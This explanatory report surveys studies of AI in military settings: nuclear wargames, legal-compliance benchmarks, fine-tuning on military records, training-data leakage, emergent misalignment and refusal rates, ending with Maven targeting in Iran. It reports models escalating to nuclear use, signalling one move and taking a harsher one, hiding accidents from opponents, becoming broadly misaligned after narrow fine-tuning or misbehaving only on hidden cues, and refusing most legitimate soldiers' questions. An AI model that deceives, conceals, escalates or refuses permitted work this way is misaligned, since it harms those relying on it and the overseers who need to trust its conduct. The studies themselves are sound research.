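In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. One has better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other has a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

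On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven were conventional escalations, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The program gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions.

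| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | never | once, by choice | twice, by accident |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In the first row, Payne counts a game if the model reached the level of limited nuclear use or anything above it, and the levels above include two threats. In a few of these games, the model may therefore have threatened cities without having used a nuclear weapon. Even so, the models reached this level in most of their games, and they usually discussed tactical nuclear weapons as one more tool. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, since its written reasoning repeatedly limited strikes to military targets.

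In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The mildest action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Threats seldom made the opponent back down; it de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The models' signals were also unreliable, and Claude's reliability varied with the level of escalation. At low levels, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but from a nuclear demonstration to limited nuclear use, 70 percent of its actions went beyond what it had signaled. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

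### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. For Claude and Gemini, the average level of action was nearly the same in both kinds of game. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 78 without a deadline (roughly a major conventional assault) to 200 with one (between moving tactical nuclear weapons forward and a nuclear test explosion). GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one.

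One of those eight was a contest over mineral deposits that ended after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. If the three models had been tested only in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 would have been rated by far the most cautious.

Each deadline belongs to a scenario with its own text, so the two groups of games differ in wording as well as timing. In one scenario, the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another mentions the nuclear taboo and then adds that "all options must be considered" when a nation faces destruction. A model that chooses nuclear weapons after reading this may be reacting to the text as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate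 the two. The mineral contest is better evidence for the deadline's effect because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice against other models.

The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three levels higher. Each nuclear-level action had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of an accident, depending on the danger of miscalculation. At 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

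Both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war were accidents. In one, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, the level just below the top, where any accident leads to all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, and the program raised that choice by three levels. The only deliberate all-out attack was Gemini's, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy strike.

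Only the side that caused an accident learned that it was unintended. The prompt included a suggestion that this side consider telling the opponent, but no model ever did, and some planned to exploit the impression of recklessness. The opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression and had little reason to do otherwise, because they saw only the action.

### Advice on a single decision

Six months later, a different kind of test produced much calmer results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed list. They created 9,514 prompts by inserting different real countries and adding or removing certain sentences. Each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. The order of the options changed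 at random between runs, so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for a preference about policy.

Half of the scenarios concern escalation. In these, a model can choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

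The other scenarios cover arms control, another state's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Every model advised against building them at least 99 percent of the time. A model's answers in one area did not reliably predict its answers in another. Gemini most often recommended no escalation in a crisis, but on arms control, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70 percent of answers.

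The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Five-way agreement is a strict standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would meet it on only 44 percent of prompts (0.85⁵). Even so, on 24 percent of the prompts, the five runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is the model's usual one. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

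The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, nuclear options made up an average of 31 percent of the eight models' answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because a good adviser might take a country's actual policy into account, and Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of written answers for China, a quarter cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The ranking may not hold for other kinds of force. In an earlier benchmark led by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter summarize, seven older models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

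Fixed options can also force an answer that a model would not otherwise give. The team reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing cooperation with conditions on arms control. The "refusals" to cooperate on arms control may therefore be less hawkish than they look.

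### Why the two tests give such different results

Part of the contrast arises because Payne reports the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, whereas the benchmark reports the share of individual answers. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions, each independent of the others, would use them at least once in 28 percent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length.

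Payne's results also allow a rough estimate of the share of decisions that reached limited nuclear use or higher. The paper counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made one more on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 658, or 11 percent, so the true share lies between 4 and 11 percent. This is above the benchmark's 2 percent but far below 64 to 86 percent. At least 41 percent of all choices in Payne's games were on the nuclear part of the list, compared with 8 to 23 percent in the benchmark, although that part of Payne's list includes milder steps, such as moving weapons forward.

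Both tests included GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers in the benchmark, but reached nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The difference between these results must come from the situation the researchers placed the model in, including their prompts and settings.

The benchmark and the game differ in several ways at once. In the benchmark, a model advises a state on one decision, nothing happens afterwards, and choosing not to escalate carries no penalty. In the game, the model leads the state, an opponent reacts, and ground lost through restraint is still lost on the next turn. Repeated play can also change behavior gradually. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a game built on Rivera and colleagues' design and assigned an estimated number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian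 or dual-use target. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Which test is more relevant depends on the product. The benchmark roughly matches a staff officer asking a chatbot to compare five options. Payne's game is closer to software that simulates how a plan would unfold against an enemy, as the Pentagon intends its Thunderforge project to do. Neither test includes the person who would read the advice and accept or reject it.

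### What makes the models escalate

The evidence is strongest for prompts, which are easy to vary on their own. Elbaum and Panter cut the score by 57 percent by changing the prompt. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the nation's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Changing the country's name had a larger effect than adding these sentences.

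The training that developers give public models after pretraining probably makes them less likely to escalate. GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear attacks per game and GPT-4 launched none, and this is the closest these studies come to comparing two models that differ only in that training. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base's prompts left out the list of past actions to fit its smaller context window. A model without the later training also follows instructions badly, so some of its choices may have been closer to random than aggressive.

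Such training does not guarantee restraint, however. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had both received it and still used nuclear weapons, while Mistral-7B, with much less of it, escalated less than GPT-4. Payne suspects that later training also explains why GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games and stopped short of the highest level under pressure. In this view, training sets a threshold for escalation that the model can still cross when it faces a deadline. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because the company doesn't publish the details of the training.

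The rules of a game can produce escalation regardless of the model's own tendencies. In Payne's simulation, each action has a value, and the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two values. A lead of five points wins. If the opponent launches a major conventional assault, valued at 80, then returning to pre-crisis positions, valued at 0, leaves a difference of 80, while the smallest concession, valued at −5, leaves a difference of 85. Whatever the opponent does, a concession loses more territory than any other kind of action. Another rule discounts threats against cities until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so tactical nuclear use makes later threats against cities more effective.

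The models didn't see these values, but they saw the territorial balance every turn and could have learned the pattern. The scenario texts also discouraged concessions, for instance by warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down. The lack of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it first appears. A version of the game in which a concession could end the crisis on tolerable terms would show whether the models avoid concessions in general or avoided them here only because conceding was a losing move.

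The rules of Rivera and colleagues' game can't fully explain why all the models built up their forces, because disarmament improved a nation's political stability and its influence abroad. The models' written reasons often equated military spending with security.

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models escalate because their training data includes international relations scholarship, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they subside. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both explanations are plausible, but no study has tested them, and the models in these studies also differ in many other ways that their developers keep secret.

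The models advised against building nuclear weapons in 99 percent of cases, which would be unlikely if their training text had given them a general preference for force. They may instead have absorbed the usual opinion on each question, and the usual opinion on nuclear proliferation is firmly negative. Lamparth and colleagues expect fine-tuning on military text to shift a model's preferences without guaranteeing any particular behavior.

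### Civilian targets and missing information

Escalation scores don't measure whether an attack is legal. Drinkall used a game to test the legality of attacks chosen by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the game, six nations fight an air war over 14 turns. The 30 available actions include strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five kinds of dual-use target, which serve both civilians and the military, such as bridges and power plants. Drinkall ran 30 games per model, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

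Llama ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 66.7 percent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per game. Six nations with three actions a turn can take up to 252 actions in a game, and choosing at random from the list would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets, so the models avoided these targets most of the time. But deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients is a war crime even if it happens rarely. The casualty estimates are less reliable than the strike counts because each one averages only three historical attacks.

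The region made no detectable difference to strikes on civilian targets, but Gemini struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. The crisis descriptions differed only in location. With ten games per region and model, smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model wrote its own plan, and the researchers checked whether it complied with the law of war. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify that a rule applied. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected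 status.

Small models matter because jamming can cut a unit off from a distant data center. Engineers often compress them further by storing each weight with fewer bits. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B's weights from 16 bits to 4, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. The quality of its tactical decisions fell proportionally less, from 0.17 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A military therefore can't assume that test results for the full version of a model apply to the compressed version it fields.

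The benchmark also simulates the incomplete and contradictory information of a real battlefield. When 40 percent of the sentences in a scenario were missing, the decision quality of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60 percent missing it fell to 0.52. It fell even further, to 0.48, when Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the other, and they seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. An enemy could exploit this by planting false reports.

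Three of the nine tested models also did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models that used the checklists agreed with human experts in 89 percent of cases on average. That level of agreement is high enough to distinguish 92 percent compliance from 31 percent, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

Refusal rates were a poor sign of safety. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8 percent, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the comparably violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. Since the prompts contained no country names, the models may have recognized the conflicts from other details.

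Five of the nine models have a mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Using this mode raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because the models then checked in writing whether a target was protected. Li and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive approach for military use: instructing models to list three legal constraints before recommending an action. They tested only the built-in reasoning modes, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

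## Training language models on military records, 2024–2026

The language models in these wargames had learned about war from general text. Several developers have trained models on military material, mostly doctrine, manuals and policy, which describe how operations should go. Records of real operations are rarer in this training, although the Pentagon now wants to use them.

### Four models and their training data

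Scale AI, a US company that labels data and builds software for the military, announced Defense Llama in November 2024. The same month, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a model by researchers with links to the Chinese army. In March 2025, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building a model from intercepted Palestinian communications. The best-documented model comes from the US company EdgeRunner AI. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built it to run on a soldier's own computer without a network connection.

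| Model | Starting point | Military training data | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Meta's Llama 3 | Doctrine, the law of war, Pentagon policy | None known |
| ChatBIT | An early Llama with 13 billion parameters | About 100,000 military dialogue records | A comparison with other models, method unexplained |
| EdgeRunner 20B | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs made from military documents and websites | Four military and six general tests |
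| Unit 8200's model | Not disclosed | Intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages | None known |

Scale AI offered Defense Llama for planning operations and studying an enemy's weaknesses. One of its advertisements showed the model recommending guided bombs for destroying a concrete building, and targeting experts told the news site The Intercept that the advice was worthless. One bad answer isn't enough to judge the model, but Scale AI has published no better evidence of its performance.

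ChatBIT's developers wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured capability. It is unknown whether the Chinese army used the model.

Only Unit 8200's model is reported to have been trained on a large volume of intercepted communications. Its developers needed them because most Arabic text on the internet is in the standard written language, while people speak in dialects. They intended the model to answer questions about people under surveillance. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and reporters could not establish whether the unit later put it into service.

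### How close EdgeRunner came to GPT-5

Other language models generated EdgeRunner's 1.6 million question-and-answer training pairs. One model summarized each document. A second used the summary and a passage from the document to write several questions with answers. A third checked each pair and kept, corrected or discarded it. This method is cheap, but if the second model gets a rule wrong and the third doesn't catch it, EdgeRunner 20B learns the incorrect rule as doctrine.

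FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on four military tests. They ran each test at three settings for how much the models reason before answering, which gave twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

The paper's claim of "parity" therefore rests largely on differences that were not statistically significant, and a short test can fail to detect a real difference. On the 142-question test of cyber operations, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, but this difference was not statistically significant. On the general test of military knowledge, which is much more informative because it has 5,000 questions, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 at the medium and high settings and about 5 percent more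 at the low setting.

EdgeRunner 20B may have had an advantage on that larger test, because the software that wrote the training questions also helped write the test questions. Army officers vetted the test questions, and the team removed near-duplicates of training examples, but questions from the same software may still resemble each other in style and emphasis. The cyber test was the only one a person wrote without AI.

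Even with these reservations, a model that fits on a laptop came close to a leading commercial model of 2025 on questions about doctrine. The fine-tuning also did little damage to the model's general abilities. The new model was significantly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 comparisons on general tests of science, mathematics and similar skills.

### Models that only read military data

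Most military use of language models does not involve training them on military data. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which already had 1.7 million users. According to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data in its own environment and does not use it to train models.

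In May 2026, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to deploy AI on networks that carry secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcement covers deployment, which lets a model read classified reports, but not training.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreements allow the Pentagon to give the companies test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, and they call for "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A company could refine its models without training on any military document, for example by writing its own exercises after a briefing. The published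 passages don't establish whether the companies trained on military documents.

If a company trained a model on a test dataset, the Pentagon could no longer rely on that dataset to evaluate the model. The model might score well by repeating answers it had seen, much as the networks in the MSTAR radar tests scored well by recognizing terrain they had seen in training.

### The plan to train on classified data

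In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported a Pentagon plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go to a data center accredited for classified work and be trained there on the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

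The secret military records used for training could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Earlier contracts of this kind covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data. OpenAI and xAI were the most likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Engadget adds that a model trained on secret records could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

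Before training models on classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well they perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The test could show whether the data center works and whether training improves a model's answers about images. It would reveal little about whether a model trained on intelligence reports might repeat names and plans from them, which is the main danger of such training.

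As of early December 2026, there was no public report that training on classified data had begun. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers the Pentagon's classified systems in September but describes only a switch from Anthropic's models to its competitors' models. The lack of reports is weak evidence that training had not started, since a secret program would not have to be announced.

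### How a secret gets into an answer

For most sentences in its training text, a language model can predict the next word from general knowledge of language and the subject. It can't guess an informant's name this way, so it can lower its loss on a passage containing the name only by storing the name in its weights, which is called memorization. Memorization is more likely when the same passage appears many times in the data, and military reports often contain text copied from other reports.

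A report might identify an informant in a certain port by a name five tokens long. Before training on the report, the model has almost no chance of producing that name. If training raises the probability of each token to 0.95, the model will produce the full name 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵) when a question leads it to the start of the name.

Even a rare leak is dangerous if a user can keep asking. If one answer in 1,000 contains the name, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need to tell the real name from invented ones, but the real name may come up more often than any single invented one.

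Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that such extraction works on a real model. They recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 was a general model trained on web pages, so the experiment doesn't show how often a military model would leak its training data.

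File permissions can't stop a model trained on classified documents from revealing their contents to users who aren't allowed to open them. On an ordinary classified network, each document has a list of people who may open it, and the server checks the list every time someone tries. After training, the document's influence is spread across weights that every user of the model shares, so the server has no separate file to restrict access to.

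Intelligence agencies limit which reports their own staff can read. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no reason to read agents' reports on Chinese military technology. If a shared model had trained on those reports, the analyst could ask it for the agents' real names. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, likewise warned that a model shared across the Pentagon could reveal information to staff without the right clearance.

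The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of secrets, but people hold different combinations of clearances, and ten groups allow 1,024 combinations. The Pentagon could also restrict a model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but then few people could use it. A filter on the model's answers would catch a person's exact name more reliably than it would catch a paraphrase that identifies the same person.

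The usual alternative is to leave secrets out of training and let the model look them up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents stay in a protected library. When the Iraq analyst asks a question, software searches only the documents that the analyst is allowed to read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to answer. German reports that such systems often delete the questions and answers at the end of a session.

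If a model looks up records instead of being trained on them, access permissions stay in force as long as the search software applies them correctly. But a model that reads a few passages at a time may miss a pattern spread over thousands of reports, and finding such patterns is part of what the Pentagon wants from training. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, described the dilemma: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." With too little information, the model can't do its job.

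### Habits that come with the facts

Models also learn the wording and judgments of the people who wrote the records. If an intelligence service calls anyone who works in a Hamas-run ministry an "operative", a language model trained on its reports will tend to do the same. This resembles the label bias reported in the training data for Lavender, but it may be harder to notice in a language model because the assumption appears in a fluent sentence rather than as a score that someone could check.

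Records may also omit what their writers didn't investigate. In a hypothetical archive of 10,000 strike reports, 9,500 end with "no civilian casualties," but investigators visited only 500 of the sites. A model trained on the archive will learn that strike reports usually end this way. It can then write the phrase about a new strike without any evidence, and a commander may mistake this habitual wording for an assessment of the strike.

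Intercepted phone conversations include jokes, exaggerations, lies and rumors. They are useful for teaching a model a dialect, which was one purpose of Unit 8200's model. They are a poor basis for claims about a particular person unless the model can identify the conversation each claim came from, which a model trained on millions of conversations usually can't do.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it answers unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" answers are those that conflict with what developers intend, such as malicious advice.

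According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with none for the original model.

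In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and the misalignment almost disappeared. Both sets of examples contained the same kind of code, so the code alone was not responsible for the misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o then answered them correctly, with obvious errors or with subtle errors. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

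The effect varies with the model and the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a much weaker effect when half of the training data was ordinary chat, with only one of six smaller models becoming significantly misaligned, at 18 percent. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on the test questions and on how strictly a grader scores the answers.

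### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, called features. They identified the features that became more active after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the most promising of these one at a time. Strengthening one that they named the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

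In this explanation, general training has already taught the model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. The easiest way to predict thousands of harmful answers is to make one of those characters more prominent, and that character then also answers questions about other subjects. The experiment is good evidence that the feature influences misaligned behavior, but it doesn't establish that every case of emergent misalignment works this way.

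Another explanation emphasizes the intention that the examples imply, which fits the security-class experiment. Others focus on the training process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards, so the starting model matters as well as the new data.

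Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, conclude that the question remains open because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods. They applied a single method to eight models and 13 training datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had worsened. A military that measured only the overall rate could therefore miss an increase in deception.

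The damage is often reversible. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to restore a model trained on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the harmless examples don't have to come from the same field as the harmful ones. But Domingues and colleagues point to research in which a remedy only hid the problem. The model passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. If the layout of a strike report became such a cue, testing a military model with ordinary chat questions would not reveal the misbehavior.

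### Whether military records would have this effect

No one appears to have published a test of whether training on military data causes emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues compiled 49 training datasets from research on this and closely related effects. The datasets cover subjects from medicine and law to extreme sports, but none is military. EdgeRunner's published tests measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so they might not have detected emergent misalignment.

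Training on lawful military doctrine seems unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. In the harmful examples from these experiments, the user asks for working code or sound medical advice and the assistant gives them something dangerous. A field manual gives a soldier correct instructions for a legitimate task, even when the task is violent. In this respect it resembles the correct advice that left GPT-4o's behavior intact, and the insecure code written for a security class.

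Operational records are harder to judge. A strike report may record a death as a success and leave out the legal reasoning that made the strike permissible. People who know the rules can supply it, but a model trained on these reports might learn that harming people is good in general. Some archives also contain unlawful orders, abusive interrogations or propaganda from captured computers. If developers turned this material into sample answers for an assistant, it would look more like the datasets that caused misalignment.

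Honest mistakes in military files could also affect how a model behaves. A file that wrongly identifies a rescue worker as a militant is confident, detailed and false, much like the subtly wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' experiment. However, GPT-4o was instructed to make that advice wrong, so all of it followed the same pattern, while mistakes in real files have many causes and are mixed with correct entries. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on material written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. That makes a strong effect from ordinary human error less likely, but the team did not test military files.

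An army could test this before training on secret records. It could fine-tune one copy of a model on lawful strike reports, a second on the same reports altered to present unlawful strikes as approved, and a third on civilian accident reports in the same format, then ask all three about unrelated subjects. If only the second copy's behavior changed, the approval of wrongdoing would be the likely cause. If the first copy's behavior also changed, violent content could be enough to cause the change.

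### Refusals of legitimate questions

Developers train public models to refuse requests that seem dangerous, and this training can get in the way of ordinary military work. To measure the problem, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask. One of the main authors had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The team put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. These are some of the results:

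| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

The remaining responses were mostly evasive or blank. These rates do not apply to military questions in general, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. Models would refuse far fewer questions about spare parts, for example.

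Training on 1.6 million pairs improved EdgeRunner 20B's military knowledge, but it still refused almost exactly as often as gpt-oss-20b, the model it came from. This may be because questions generated from manuals rarely resemble those that trigger a refusal. EdgeRunner Medium, which started from a model by the French company Mistral, refused much less often. The comparison doesn't include the original Mistral model, so the difference may have existed before EdgeRunner's training.

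FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals are often harmful in military work because soldiers may need information urgently while in danger, and must understand terrorist tactics to defend themselves. They want military models never to refuse a legitimate question about a mission, but would keep other safeguards, such as those against harassment or the disclosure of personal information. Their company sells military models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but a refusal is still a real problem for a medic or bomb-disposal team that needs an answer.

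All 221 questions in the test are legitimate, so a model that answered every request, including one for help with a massacre, would get a perfect score. A fair evaluation would add unlawful requests on similar subjects and measure whether the model can distinguish them from legitimate ones. The *WARBENCH* tests also showed that a low refusal rate does not necessarily indicate a lawless model.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model malicious. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, all in a few narrow areas. But when the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad advice, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. A military model with fewer refusals may therefore need closer checks on any later training.

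The Pentagon has sought a model from OpenAI that rarely refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document obtained through a lawsuit by Biddle calls for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

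## Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran and the checks on trained systems

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military planned its part of the campaign using Maven Smart System, the decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. On the first morning, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The evidence so far points to an outdated entry in a target database, although many people immediately suspected AI.

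### What Maven Smart System had become

By 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System combined detectors, databases and a language model in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said it merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue.

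*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the language model, Anthropic's Claude, quickly scanned and summarized relevant documents. An officer looking at one target might therefore see a box that a detector drew on an image, a database entry and the language model's summary. The detector can misread the image, the database can describe a building as it was ten years ago, and the language model can misstate a document or accurately summarize a false one.

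In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the US said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped choose the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Most published measurements of the system concern speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a team of 20 in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison doesn't include how many of the targets were correct. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

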